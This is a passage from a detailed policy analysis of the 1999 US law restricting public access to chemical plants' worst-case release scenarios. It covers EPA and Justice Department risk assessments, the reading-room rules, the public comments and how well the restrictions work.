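Congress ordered two further kinds of access. One was for qualified researchers, including those from industry and public-interest groups. EPA had 180 days to set up a system that would give them the scenarios with the plants' names, on condition that they didn't pass the data on. Researchers could then have answered whether plants with worse scenarios, or with better-informed neighbours, went on to become safer, which neither side could settle in 1999. They could have analysed the whole country and published their findings without naming a plant.

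The deadline passed on February 1, 2000. In the rule issued that August, EPA is only "authorized" to give researchers the data under such a system. In March 2003, GAO reported that EPA was not developing one. It is unclear whether EPA began work on one later.

The other was a central database that the public could read but not copy electronically or mechanically. The Act says EPA "shall" establish it but sets no deadline. In the rule, this too became something EPA is authorised to do, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) still had that wording in August 2026. GAO's 2003 account of how the public could see the scenarios doesn't mention such a database, and there is no sign that it ever opened. The reading rooms provide much the same access on paper, but a resident has to travel to one.

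### One public meeting per plant

While the government worked on the rule, Congress required nearly every plant to hold a public meeting about its plan, including a summary of the scenarios, by February 1, 2000. Plants with only Program 1 processes, the lowest tier, were exempt. Small businesses could instead post a written summary, for example on a town noticeboard.

EPA and FBI's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), a notice to plant managers, explains that several plants could share a public meeting and that managers could choose how to announce it, for example on the radio, in a newsletter or with a note in utility bills. An open meeting held in the year before the Act also counted if it had covered the same information.

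Each plant then had to certify to the director of the FBI, by June 5, 2000, that it had held its meeting or posted its summary. EPA could sue a plant that failed to comply, but residents could not. EPA set no minimum attendance for the meetings. Neither agency seems to have published a count of the certifications, so it's hard to say how many meetings took place.

Plants had to hold a meeting only once. A plant that came under the Risk Management Program after June 21, 1999, never had to hold one, and the Act gave people who moved to the area later no right to another. The meetings were a useful stopgap in a year when residents could get little other information, but they couldn't replace continuing access.

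### The exemption for fuels

The Act's "fuels regulatory relief", which has little to do with terrorism, stops EPA from regulating a flammable substance under the programme solely because it burns or explodes, if a site uses it as fuel or sells it as fuel at retail. A seller counts as a retailer if it earns more than half of its income from direct sales to end users or sells more than half of its fuel, by volume, through a cylinder exchange. The programme still covers propane at a wholesaler, or at a chemical plant that uses it as a raw material.

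Before the Act, EPA had been working on a narrower exemption for processes with up to 67,000 pounds of flammable fuel, but Congress set no upper limit.

Exempt sites file no plan, so even the local fire brigade gets no scenario from them. Congress expected the national fire code for propane to fill this gap, and told GAO to check within two years. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2001) described the code's new edition. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety group pushing revised fire code for propane storage sites* reported that the revision put more emphasis on effects outside the site and called for a written fire safety analysis at sites storing more than 4,000 gallons. The code becomes law only where a state or town adopts it. A year later, four national organisations, two of them representing firefighters, told GAO that plans should cover propane because it was more hazardous than some chemicals already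 on the list.

### Which duties the government carried out

Congress attached several reports and a review to the Act. The government's record on these and the Act's other duties is mixed:

| Duty | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public meetings | February 1, 2000 | No published count |
| Access system for researchers | February 1, 2000 | EPA was not developing one in March 2003 |
| Rule on public access | August 5, 2000 | Issued August 4, 2000 |
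| Attorney General's interim report on plant security | August 5, 2000 | Sent to Congress May 30, 2002 |
| GAO report on the propane code | August 5, 2001 | Published July 6, 2001 |
| GAO report on information for emergency responders | August 5, 2002 | Published July 31, 2002 |
| Attorney General's final report on plant security | August 5, 2002 | Still missing in January 2003 |
| President's review of the rule | August 5, 2005 | Unclear |
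| Read-only public database | None | No sign that it opened |

The Attorney General's reports, the most important for security, were supposed to examine how vulnerable plants were to attack and whether the accident-prevention rules also helped against deliberate releases. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2002) found that the interim report was 12 pages long and drew on visits to 11 chemical manufacturers, which the Department of Justice had chosen in consultation with the industry's trade association. Only about 1,500 of the 15,000 plants under the programme made chemicals, so the findings had little bearing on waterworks, cold stores and the other plants.

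The interim report stated that security at chemical plants was roughly equal to standard practice in most industries. GAO couldn't establish what work supported this, and the department had not let GAO meet the people who made the visits. The public couldn't judge the report either, because the department withheld it on national security grounds. In July 2002, the department did publish a method the project had produced for companies to assess their own vulnerability.

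The department told GAO that it lacked the money for the final report. It estimated the cost at $7 million without explaining the figure, and did not ask Congress for funds until its budget request for 2003. GAO concluded that the department should have used money it already had. The department had a partial excuse. Congress had ordered a study of a danger it considered urgent, but the appropriations committees objected when the department first tried to fund it, by moving $750,000 to the project in March 2000. Congress later gave the department $600,000 to develop the method.

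Dingell (2003) complained to President Bush that January that the final report was more than five months late and that the Attorney General had not answered two letters about it. It is unclear whether the report ever reached Congress. The government had restricted the scenarios on time, but in February 2004, more than four years after the Act, GAO told Congress that the government still had not comprehensively assessed the chemical industry's vulnerability to terrorist attacks. These delays fit Orum's warning that secrecy would breed complacency, although disputes over money explain at least part of them.

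For its report on emergency responders, *Chemical Safety* (2002), GAO interviewed 51 firefighters and planners in ten communities. Responders in seven of the communities thought the risk management plans gave them adequate information. Other responders complained that the plans were too long to take to an accident, or that responders had no way to check the plans. EPA had reviewed only about 15 percent of the plans by September 2001, and some of those reviews consisted only of reading the plan. EPA also didn't know how many local responders had received the plans for their area, although the Act preserved their access.

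The President was supposed to re-evaluate the rule within six years and, if he left it unchanged, publish a notice explaining why. The text in force in August 2026 dates from August 4, 2000, and shows no amendments, but no notice of a completed review seems to have been published.

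## How the government weighed terrorism against accident prevention in 2000

President Clinton assigned the two assessments required by the 1999 Act only in late January 2000, almost halfway through the year Congress had allowed. He gave the terrorism question to the Attorney General, whose department includes the FBI, and the accident question to EPA, so each agency assessed the danger it had already been warning about. Both assessments are dated April 18, and the two agencies published a proposed rule based on them nine days later.

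### The Justice Department's case

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) relies on trends because there were too few attacks to count. It covers terrorism in the United States and abroad, and the growing interest of terrorists and other criminals in weapons of mass destruction. According to the summary that the department and EPA published with the proposed rule, the department reasoned that attackers increasingly wanted mass casualties but found such weapons hard to make or obtain, so releasing chemicals from an industrial site might look easier to them. The department concluded that the risk of someone attempting this in the foreseeable future was "both real and credible".

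The department supported this with a few incidents. Law enforcement had twice in two years caught domestic groups plotting to cause a release. Foreign militaries and some terrorist groups had caused releases abroad, and the department cited examples from Bosnia. These cases show that a deliberate release is possible and that a few Americans were willing to try one. They are little help in estimating how much the scenarios would add to the risk, which is what Congress had asked. Commenters on the proposed rule pointed out that the American suspects had personal knowledge of the plants they chose, and the agencies did not dispute it.

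On the effect of posting the scenarios, the department's argument was mainly about convenience. The database would give an attacker "one-stop shopping" among 15,000 plants. The department sorted the data by how much each kind would help:

| Kind of data | What it includes | The department's view |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Distance, number of residents, schools and parks within the circle, maps | Greatest risk, because people could use it to compare plants |
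| The release | Chemical, quantity, rate, duration, kind of accident | Less sensitive, but still an appreciable risk |
| Safeguards | Barriers and safety systems that the scenario takes into account | Least likely to help an attacker, or already easy to find |

The Justice Department considered distance and population the most dangerous figures to release, but residents need the same figures to learn whether an accident could reach them. The department thought information about safeguards was the least useful to an attacker, and the agencies proposed to put it online. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the 1999 warning by EPA's chief information officer that terrorists might use the data to find the weakest plants.

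The department cared as much about how people would get the data as about what it contained. Its main worry was that people could get it anonymously, a concern the FBI had raised in 1998. Because criminals usually avoid personal contact while planning, the department expected that having to ask an official for the scenarios would deter some of them. This is plausible, but the two American plots are a poor test of it, because people who already know a plant don't need to ask about it.

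The department's next concern was searchability. Many plants had already described their scenarios in online executive summaries, but nobody could sort 15,000 summaries by distance or population. The department was also concerned that readers would trust an official document. It accepted that visitors might post handwritten notes on the Internet, but thought that readers would trust these less and that copying them into a large database would take a lot of work. It worried almost as much about paper copies that people could take home as about the Internet, since anyone could scan the copies.

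### EPA's accident figures

EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000) could not measure the effect of disclosure, because almost nobody had seen the scenarios yet. The agency instead used accident reports and the experience of other disclosure programmes.

In their first plans, 1,086 plants reported 1,913 accidents over five years. These killed 33 people, injured more than 8,000 and forced about 221,000 to evacuate or shelter indoors. EPA estimated the cost at $3.25 billion, or about $650 million a year. About 94 percent was property damage and lost production, and EPA estimated the lost production by doubling the property damage. Deaths accounted for about 5 percent, and medical treatment, evacuation and sheltering for less than 1 percent. By this estimate, companies bore most of the cost, which they already had good reason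 to avoid.

All 33 deaths were on site. But EPA also described an ammonia leak at a Florida ice plant in January 2000, after which a 70-year-old neighbour with heart disease and emphysema collapsed and died. EPA called it the first toxic release in the United States known to have contributed to a death outside a plant through chemical exposure. The plans also cover only a fraction of hazardous releases. Over the same five years, the government received reports of more than 25,000 releases, mostly without reliable information on the harm they did.

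EPA argued that regulation alone had not stopped chemical accidents, since almost 80 percent of those reported in the plans had happened at sites already under the federal workplace-safety standard. In the seven industries it examined, the number of accidents per year rose from 281 in 1995 to 357 in 1998. EPA described the count as fairly constant, and some of the rise may reflect better records of recent accidents, but the figures show no decline.

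### Did bad publicity make polluters cut emissions?

EPA's main evidence for the benefits of disclosure came from the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported emissions of a fixed list of chemicals fell by 43 percent between 1988 and 1997, while industry grew. EPA accepted that publicity was one of several causes, and that some companies had merely changed how they estimated their emissions.

To look at publicity separately, EPA searched newspapers and trade journals for companies that reporters had repeatedly called the country's worst polluters. Appendix D gives results for seven, which cut their releases and transfers of toxic chemicals by 65 to 95 percent between 1990 and 1996. EPA presented these cuts as 1.5 to 2.2 times the general trend. It also looked at plants that the press had named as the worst in their states, and compared some of them with similar plants that had escaped attention.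 The publicised plants generally made large cuts and the others did not.

EPA called this analysis informal and said it was not a robust statistical test. It has several problems:

- **Different yardsticks.** The 43 percent covers a fixed list of chemicals from 1988 to 1997. The company figures cover all reported releases and transfers from 1990 to 1996.
- **Size.** Reporters picked the largest polluters, which had the most to cut. They were also likely to look better later if reporters had caught them in an unusually bad year. One publicised plant in Tennessee released tens of millions of pounds a year, while the plant EPA compared it with released about a million.
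- **Timing.** Emissions at three Louisiana plants rose by between 71 and 126 percent in the early 1990s, while newspapers were already criticising them, and then fell steeply by 1994. EPA counted all three as successes. If a fall several years later counts, it is hard to see what would have counted as a failure.
- **A plant that got worse.** EPA wrote in its main text that every publicised plant had reduced its emissions. Appendix D includes one in Montana whose emissions rose by 12 percent.

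The best single case is a Montana refinery that the press had criticised for releasing xylene, a toxic solvent. It cut its xylene releases by 86 percent and its total releases by 64 percent, while its parent company's total stayed about the same. Comparing plants within one company rules out some other explanations, but this is only one refinery.

Industry-minded commenters made similar points about size, and attributed the emissions cuts to economics and clean-air rules. The Department of Justice and EPA replied that even publicised plants with fairly low emissions had cut more than plants the press ignored. This partly answers the objection about size, but the comparison covered only a handful of cases. Academics have since tested the effect of disclosure much more carefully.

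### Evidence closer to accidents

Routine emissions are a poor stand-in for accidents, which are unplanned and often have several causes. EPA therefore also counted sudden releases in Massachusetts, Connecticut, Virginia and New Jersey. Hazardous releases from fixed sites fell by about 60 percent between 1992 and 1999. Oil spills and transport accidents, which had been subject to less right-to-know disclosure, showed no clear trend. EPA took the difference as a sign that public scrutiny had made plants more careful.

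EPA's own tables show that almost two-thirds of the fall in hazardous releases happened between 1994 and 1995, when the count dropped from 470 to 279. Oil spills and transport releases also dropped by about a fifth that year, so a change in reporting may explain part of the fall. The workplace-safety standard, which applied to many of the fixed sites, had also just taken effect for most purposes in 1994. EPA's comparison can't separate the effect of scrutiny from that of the standard.

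Delaware and Nevada, which already had their own accident-prevention laws, provide more direct evidence. A number of plants there switched chemicals or reduced their stocks to avoid filing a federal plan that the public could read. EPA argued that cost was an unlikely motive, because these plants had already paid for most of the same safety measures under state law. New Jersey is a less useful example. More than two-thirds of the plants originally registered there changed chemicals or cut stocks, but they may have done so to avoid programme fees of $10,000 to $100,000 a year.

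The other example involved an actual scenario. In late 1999 the Washington Post ran articles about a large sewage works, using scenario information that the works had voluntarily included in its executive summary, and reported faults in its safeguards. The operator promised to fix the faults and moved its existing plan to replace chlorine forward by a year and a half. The publicity appears to have sped up the plan. Because the scenario information was already public, the example supports both those who wanted more disclosure and those who thought the current amount was enough.

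### Few people ask for paper

EPA's strongest finding was that people use information much more when they can get it easily. The public made about 3,500 requests a year to local emergency planning committees for chemical inventories, roughly one per committee. One website with data from the Toxics Release Inventory received 240,000 searches a year. Another, Scorecard, which ranked plants and explained the health effects of their emissions, served about 600,000 pages a month.

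These numbers don't measure the same thing, since one visitor can open dozens of pages. The websites also covered different data. But the gap is so large that the conclusion probably still holds. New Jersey had collected accident-prevention reports since 1988 and provided them on request, but fewer than ten people or organisations had ever asked for them.

The public meetings that Congress had required were not much more popular. One California agency held seven, advertised each twice in a local paper and wrote to 500 to 1,000 nearby households each time, but typically only two to five people came. But about 500 attended a meeting in a Nevada town that had suffered two major accidents in 11 years. By April 2000, several weeks before the deadline, about 5,000 plants, a third of the total, had certified to the FBI that they had held a meeting or posted a notice, according to an interim EPA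 count.

Nobody had asked for the version of the scenarios that left out the plants' names. EPA thought people needed the names, and needed to see many plans at once to compare them. A resident comparing one waterworks with the rest would have to look at nearly 1,900 processes.

EPA concluded that convenient public access would probably bring significant reductions in accidents beyond those from the prevention rules, but it could not say how large. The evidence is mostly about routine emissions and individual stories, which is weak support for the word "significant". Still, the finding about ease of access gives good reason to think that inconvenient disclosure would achieve little.

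### Objections and replies

The Department of Justice and EPA received 68 written comments on the proposed rule and heard nine speakers at a hearing in May. Several commenters called both assessments fundamentally flawed because neither had estimated the size of the risk or the benefit. The agencies answered that they had little time, that the Risk Management Program was new and that they had no sound basis for estimating the probability of an accident or an attack. That defence was fair, but they also said that they did not need such estimates to decide how to distribute the scenarios, which is harder to accept. The Act required them to minimise several dangers at once, and knowing that each danger existed was not enough to compare their sizes.

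One commenter pointed out that accidents had caused many casualties while no terrorist attack on an American plant had succeeded, and accused the agencies of acting on "greatly exaggerated fears of the unknown". The agencies replied that law enforcement had stopped two plots, that a successful attack could be devastating and that the odds of one were increasing. They were right that a lack of past attacks doesn't make the risk zero. But as evidence that the odds were rising they cited a general trend in terrorism, which doesn't show how much releasing the scenarios would add to the risk.

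Others argued that posting the scenarios could add little because similar information was already public. The agencies replied that nobody had assembled it into a national collection as complete and easy to search, and that working out scenarios from other data took significant effort and know-how. But EPA had written in its assessment that determined people or groups could do it "relatively easily". An attacker is presumably more determined than a curious resident, so the effort would deter residents more than attackers. The agencies' reply is stronger for comparisons across the whole country, which would require thousands of calculations even from a determined person.

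EPA had an example of an alleged plot made without the official data. The FBI had arrested two men accused of planning to blow up a propane storage site in California, and the site released its worst-case scenario only afterwards. Residents of a nearby housing estate, who had lacked this information, told reporters that the developers had assured them there was nothing to worry about.

Another commenter asked why the government did not also remove baseball schedules and stadium capacities from the Internet, since a terrorist could use them to estimate casualties. The agencies answered that a stadium's capacity gives only the number of people present, while a plant's worst-case scenario also gives the area and the kinds of buildings affected. They added that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, could itself become a weapon. The second point is stronger and justifies treating plants differently.

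Some commenters called the proposal "arbitrary and capricious", a legal ground for overturning a rule, because EPA had found that easy access matters and the agencies then proposed to make access difficult. The agencies replied that the Act required them to consider both assessments together, and that they could have been stricter, for example by letting each person see information on only one plant a year. They could have, but that doesn't show that the option they chose was right.

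The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) made the opposite complaint, that the proposal failed to stop activist groups from spreading the scenarios. Other commenters wanted the Justice Department to consider industrial spies and people looking for ingredients for illegal drugs. The agencies said that Congress had not asked about those dangers and that they had no time to assess them.

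### The two arguments that decided it

In the final rule, the Department of Justice and EPA admitted that they could not estimate how many deaths different ways of disclosing the scenarios would cause or prevent. They still rejected unrestricted disclosure because they expected a deliberate chemical release to do much more harm than an accidental one, and because they expected the added risk of attack to begin immediately, while safety improvements would take time.

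The argument that an attack would do more harm than an accident is reasonable if it refers to ordinary accidents. The accidents in the plans killed fewer than seven people a year on average, and an attacker who wanted mass casualties would be trying to kill far more. The argument is weaker if it compares the worst attack with the worst accident, because Bhopal, which EPA treated as an accident, killed thousands of people. More importantly, the harm from an attack counts against publication only to the extent that publication makes an attack more likely or more harmful.

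More than three years after September 11, Schierow (2005) reported in *Chemical Plant Security*, written for Congress's research service, that few terrorists had tried to attack American chemical facilities, and that the near-term risk of death and injury from terrorism was therefore low compared with the risk from accidents. This is evidence against the claim that severity alone made terrorism the larger danger, but it does not show that the restrictions were unnecessary, because the scenarios were off the Internet throughout that period.

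The argument about timing also has some force, because the government couldn't get the copies back, as Scannell had told Congress in 1999. But some of EPA's own evidence counts against it. The plants in Delaware and Nevada cut their stocks before anyone could read their plans, because they expected disclosure. The government could have used that effect by announcing that the scenarios would go online after a delay of, for example, three years. Plants would have had a reason to act at once, and attackers would have gained nothing in the meantime. The agencies don't seem to have considered this.

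Timing also matters less over a longer period. If a plant replaces chlorine with bleach, the benefit lasts as long as the plant runs, and an attacker can no longer release the chlorine. The agencies agreed that informed communities could better prevent and prepare for releases of any kind, but said EPA had not shown that this benefit would outweigh the added danger. The Justice Department had not shown that the danger would outweigh the benefit.

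### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows what information was missing. Suppose the only choice is between publishing the scenarios online and withholding them, and the only harm that matters is deaths. Publishing is better if

**r × A > Δp × H**

where A is the number of people who die in accidents each year, r is the share of those deaths that publishing would prevent, Δp is the increase in the yearly chance of a successful attack, and H is the number of people such an attack would kill. The left side is the accident harm avoided and the right side is the attack harm added.

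All the numbers that follow are invented, except for one multiplier. Suppose accidents kill 10 people a year and publishing would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which saves one life a year. Suppose a successful attack would kill 1,000. Publishing then breaks even if it raises the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000. The upper end of the 1997 estimate by Aegis, the security contractor, was a sevenfold increase. If that multiplier applies here, the answer depends on how likely an attack was to begin with:

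| Yearly chance of attack if withheld | If published | Attack deaths added per year | Accident deaths avoided per year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 in 100,000 | 0.06 | 1 | Publish |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 1 | Publish |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 in 1,000 | 6 | 1 | Withhold |
| 1 in 100 | 7 in 100 | 60 | 1 | Withhold |

The agencies' published reasoning doesn't show which row describes the United States in 2000, and the safe record that critics cited is compatible with every row. Even if the chance of a successful attack were 1 in 100 every year, there would be a 60 percent chance of 50 years passing without one.

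If publishing prevented no accidents, the government should withhold the scenarios in every row of the table. If it prevented 30 percent of accident deaths instead of 10 percent, it would save three lives a year, but the better choice would stay the same in all four rows. If an attack killed 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the better choice in the second row would change from publishing to withholding. The agencies' argument about severity can therefore matter in a close case, but the unknown chance of attack varies by a factor of 1,000 in the table and usually matters more.

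The same is true of timing. If the safety benefits in the second row begin only after five years, while the added risk begins at once, then after ten years publishing has saved 5 lives and caused an expected 6 deaths, so withholding looks slightly better. After 20 years, publishing looks better, having saved 15 lives and caused an expected 12 deaths. The delay doesn't change the result in the third row, because there publishing causes more expected deaths than it prevents from the start.

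The formula leaves out the possibility that disclosure could persuade plants to hold fewer dangerous chemicals, which would also reduce the harm from an attack. That supports Paul Orum's 1999 argument that the real solution was to replace the chemicals. But to cancel a sevenfold increase in the chance of attack, plants would have to cut the harm an attack could do by about 86 percent, or by about 71 percent with Aegis's lower multiplier of 3.5.

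The agencies chose a compromise between releasing the whole database and releasing nothing. They put paper copies in reading rooms and some less sensitive data online. This compromise makes sense if it removes much more of the added attack risk than of the safety benefit. The Justice Department gave plausible reasons to expect a large fall in the risk, but EPA's figures on how rarely people ask for paper records suggest that most of the benefit could disappear too.

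## How the reading rooms and other routes to the scenarios work

The Department of Justice and EPA put the rule into effect on the day they published it, August 4, 2000. Congress had given officials access to the scenarios only until the rule was published, so a gap between publication and the effective date would have cut them off. According to EPA's *Security Notice* (2013), which goes to every official who receives the scenarios, residents could check an address from October 5, 2000, and the reading rooms opened in 2001. The agencies had hoped to open the rooms by the end of 2000.

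### A visit to a reading room

The rule requires at least 50 reading rooms across the United States and its territories. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, last updated in November 2025, lists nearly 80. The Department of Justice runs most of them and EPA runs the rest. Florida has six, but thirteen states, including Minnesota, Oregon and Virginia, have none, so people there have to travel to another state to visit one. In 2009, EPA's list included at least one in every state.

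Visitors usually need an appointment. The Department of Justice's *Chemical Hazard Information* tells them to call a toll-free line at least seven days ahead, although in 2000 the agencies had planned on three. Callers give their full name, a daytime telephone number, the room they want to visit and the names of the plants. Someone from the reading room then calls back to confirm the time and give the address. EPA's rooms also require appointments, except one in Washington, D.C., where EPA still advises calling first so that staff can print the documents.

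The appointments save money, because most rooms don't keep the plans and someone has to print and deliver them. But they also prevent browsing, so anyone who wants to read about plants in other parts of the country has to know which ones to ask for.

At the reading room, the visitor shows government-issued photo identification, such as a driver's licence or passport. The visitor then signs a sheet and certifies that they have not already seen the scenarios of more than ten plants that calendar month. A false statement can be a crime. Staff check the month's sheets for the visitor's name and hand over paper copies of the scenarios. The visitor may read them and take notes by hand, but may not photocopy or remove them.

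A person can read about up to ten plants per month, however many rooms they visit. Someone who runs out of time can come back and read about the same ten plants again.

The sheets record who came and which plants they read about, and staff keep them for up to three years. Some commenters objected to the government tracking readers. The agencies answered in the preamble to the regulation that staff would file the sheets by date and not index them by name. The Privacy Act, which regulates federal files on individuals, covers records that an agency retrieves by name, so it would apply only if investigators later compiled the sheets by name.

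Filing by date protects visitors somewhat, but it makes the limit hard to enforce. Staff in one city can't see the sheets from another, so they rely on the signed statement. Two commenters proposed a national database of visitors. The agencies decided against it for the time being and said they would check a sample of sheets later to see whether the system worked.

### Plants near home or work

The agencies chose the number ten after looking at where the plants were. Of the counties with any plants, 82 percent had ten or fewer, so a resident could read about all of them in one visit. In the other 18 percent, a resident would have needed at least two months. Those counties had the most plants, so their residents arguably had the most reason to read the plans.

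The agencies first expected local emergency planning committees to fill this gap, but commenters warned that many committees were inactive, short of money or unwilling. The final rule therefore added a separate allowance at the federal reading rooms. It covers every plant in the committee area where the visitor lives or works, and any plant outside that area whose vulnerable zone reaches into it. The visitor must prove the address, for example with a driver's licence or a pay slip, and sign the sheet. These plants don't count towards the monthly limit of ten, so the visitor can still look up ten plants elsewhere for comparison.

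A local committee may also let anyone who asks read the same scenarios on paper, but not copy them. Other local agencies involved in chemical emergencies, such as police, fire and planning departments, may do the same. The proposed rule had specifically named fire departments, which a national organisation of fire officials strongly opposed. The final rule included fire departments in a broader group of agencies and let each agency decide whether to show the scenarios.

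The agencies doubted that they had the legal power to order local committees to take part, and thought that an order might raise constitutional problems. Instead, they offered each committee free binders of the scenarios for its area. EPA estimated that about 1,500 committees were active, fewer than half the total, and that 1,000 would be showing people the scenarios within three years.

Local bodies don't have to check identification, limit the number of plants a person can look up or keep records. Several commenters called this a loophole. The agencies answered that most committees had few plants in their areas and that more paperwork would discourage them from helping at all. This was a sensible tradeoff because committees were already reluctant, but it makes the most convenient route the least controlled wherever a committee offers it.

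State agencies may also show a person the scenarios, but only for plants near that person's home or work, and the agencies must ask for proof of address. Without these limits, someone could collect a whole state's scenarios at one office.

### Asking about one address

Only the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System lets a resident learn something from a plant's worst-case distance without leaving home. The user enters a street address or coordinates and gets an answer by e-mail. In 2000 the agencies expected a reply to take about two working days. People without e-mail can ask by telephone or post. According to EPA's *Vulnerable Zone Indicator System*, the agency discards the user's personal details after it replies.

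The user learns whether the address might be inside the vulnerable zone of one or more plants, in either the worst-case or an alternative scenario. The answer doesn't identify the plant or the chemical, or give the distance. A positive answer could mean a small tank half a mile away or a very large one 20 miles away. In an industrial city, many addresses probably get a positive answer, so a positive answer there is less informative.

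Some commenters feared that the service would frighten people and lower house prices. Others thought it disclosed too little, and would frighten people because they couldn't find out more without the plant's name. The agencies promised a notice explaining the service's limited purpose and the limitations of the data used to draw the zones. They refused to add plant names because anyone could then have learned them anonymously. The service instead shows users where to ask.

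The agencies changed the service's name from the proposed "risk indicator system" after commenters pointed out that a circle on a map doesn't show how likely an accident is.

When estimating paperwork, EPA expected about 20,000 people a year to use the service and only 5,000 of them to look for more information after the first answer.

### What EPA could post online

The rule lists ten items from the scenario sections that EPA may include in its online database. They are the chemical's concentration and physical state, the model used, the duration of the worst-case release, the wind speed, air stability, the local terrain, the worst-case endpoint for flammable substances, and the passive and active safeguards the plant took into account. EPA must keep the rest offline, including the chemical's name, the quantity, the release rate, the distance, the number of residents and any map.

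Much of the permitted information reveals little about a particular plant. EPA prescribes the slow wind, the stable air and, for a toxic gas, the ten-minute release, so these entries are the same at most plants. Some commenters thought the permitted items would be meaningless without the withheld ones. The agencies replied that people could use the permitted items to compare how plants reduce their risks. The safeguards are useful for this, and a resident can ask a manager about them, but the weather entries are hardly useful.

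One commenter wanted at least the chemical's name online. The agencies refused, citing "mosaic" concerns that harmless-looking items can reveal more when combined. For example, some of the withheld items could help a reader calculate the distance. The principle is sound, but EPA had already left the amounts of each plant's chemicals in the public part of the plan. If a plant had only one listed chemical, readers could still identify it after its name was removed from the scenario section.

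The division also depended on the software working correctly. In April 2001, EPA put some of the permitted items into downloadable files for the first time, but mistakenly included the radius of the vulnerable zone and the population inside it for the alternative scenarios. The May and June files had the same error. An EPA official noticed it on June 6, and EPA took the files down.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information Management* (2002) traced the mistake to poor testing. The contractor had tried the new software on only six made-up plans and had not checked whether it kept public and restricted fields apart. EPA then added checks on every release. The auditors looked at the download logs but did not publish a count, so how far the data spread is hard to judge. The items they named did not include the worst-case distances, which worried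 the Department of Justice more.

### Officials and researchers

Officials get much better access than the public. EPA sends them the scenarios in electronic form unless they ask for paper, so they can sort and compare plants, which reading-room visitors can't do. They only have to state in writing that they want the data for official use. One commenter wanted EPA to check that each official had a need to know, but the agencies thought this was impractical.

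EPA allows officials to use the scenarios for a fairly broad list of purposes. They may identify and focus on the local plants that pose the greatest risk, or compare local plants with similar ones elsewhere to judge whether the local ones do enough to prevent accidents. The agencies confirmed that enforcing the accident-prevention rules is also an official use. State and local officials may share only their own state's scenarios, and only with officials in that state or a neighbouring one.

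Any active planning committee could hold its state's scenarios on a disc, so the secrecy of the database depends partly on how well hundreds of small offices protect their copies.

The rule also authorises EPA to give the data to qualified researchers, but in 2003 EPA still had no system for doing so. The routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who may use it | What it shows | What it hides | Record it leaves |
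|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room, national allowance | Anyone with photo identification | Scenario sections for ten plants a month, anywhere in the country | All other plants that month | Name, plants read about and signed statement, for up to three years |
| Reading room, local allowance | Anyone who proves a home or work address | Scenario sections for all plants in or affecting the local committee's area | Plants elsewhere | Signed sheet, for up to three years |
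| Local committee or agency, if it takes part | Anyone | The same local plants | Plants elsewhere | None required |
| State agency, if it takes part | Anyone who proves a home or work address | The same local plants | The rest of the state | None required, but staff check the address |
| Vulnerable Zone Indicator System | Anyone asking about a US address | Whether the address might be in a vulnerable zone | Plant, chemical and distance | EPA discards personal details after replying |
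| EPA's online database, when it is open | Anyone | Ten less sensitive items | Chemical, quantity, distance, population and maps | Download logs, but no identity check |
| Official use | Federal, state and local officials | Scenario sections and EPA's database | Nothing, though other states' data require a request | Written statement of official use |
| Research | Researchers whom EPA approves | Scenario sections with plants' names | Unclear | Unclear, as EPA had no system in 2003 |

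### What ten plants a month prevents

The identification requirement is meant to deter visitors who want to browse anonymously. The monthly limit makes it hard to compare plants across the country, and the ban on photocopying is meant to prevent bulk copying.

The limit of ten plans a month is the main barrier to reading them all. There were about 15,000 plans in 2000, which would have taken one person 125 years to read, or 125 people one year. The number of plants has since fallen. *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026) cites a count of 11,510 for 2023, which would take about 96 people a year. Both estimates are somewhat high because local plants don't count towards the ten.

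By comparison, the ban on photocopying hardly slows anyone down. If copying out the main figures for one plant takes five minutes, one person with no monthly limit could copy the figures for all 15,000 plants by hand in 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks. The ban is more useful for keeping official-looking pages off the Internet. The Department of Justice expected readers to trust such pages more than handwritten notes.

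The limit is much weaker against a group. In 1999 Paul Orum's Working Group on Community Right-to-Know coordinated some 1,500 organisations. If each had sent one person to a reading room once, they could have read every plan in the country within a month, with each person spending less than an hour copying figures. They could then have legally published the figures, because the 1999 Act doesn't bind private people.

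One commenter anticipated this and asked the agencies to apply the limit to organisations. The agencies replied that they couldn't, because Congress had promised access to "any member of the public". So the rule protects against an online national database only as long as no large group makes the effort to build one.

The limit also doesn't stop someone who already has one plant in mind, as the suspects in the two American plots did, but it does hinder legitimate comparison. The plans cover nearly 1,900 waterworks processes. If each were at a separate plant, a resident would need almost 16 years to compare the local waterworks with all the others. A sample of ten may show that a similar plant operates with a much smaller zone, but it can't show what is normal for the industry.

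### Complaints about the rule

Some commenters wanted to ban handwritten notes as well, since people could post them online. The agencies read the Act as allowing notes, which seems right. They pointed out that Congress had guaranteed access to the paper copies, which would be much less useful if visitors had to rely on memory. Congress had also expressly prohibited electronic and mechanical copying from the planned read-only database but had not mentioned copying by hand.

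Others asked the government to mail paper copies to people who live far from a reading room. The agencies refused because anyone could scan the pages and an attacker could invent a "phantom residence" to receive them. They promised to choose sites for the rooms with many people and good public transport, and said that most would be in cities with relatively large minority and low-income communities. This helps people in those cities but does little for someone who lives beside a fertiliser warehouse in a rural county and depends on a local committee that may not be active.

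Critics also complained that the rule would discourage local officials from sharing information, as some already feared prosecution. The agencies confirmed that officials may share the facts and promised more guidance. They also explained that a company employee who sits on a state commission may still talk about the employer's plant, because the restrictions apply only when that person is acting for the commission.

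On the first page of its notice to officials, however, EPA uses the same sentence to permit them to share the facts and to warn them about violating federal law. A volunteer on a planning committee could reasonably decide it was safer not to discuss the scenarios at all.

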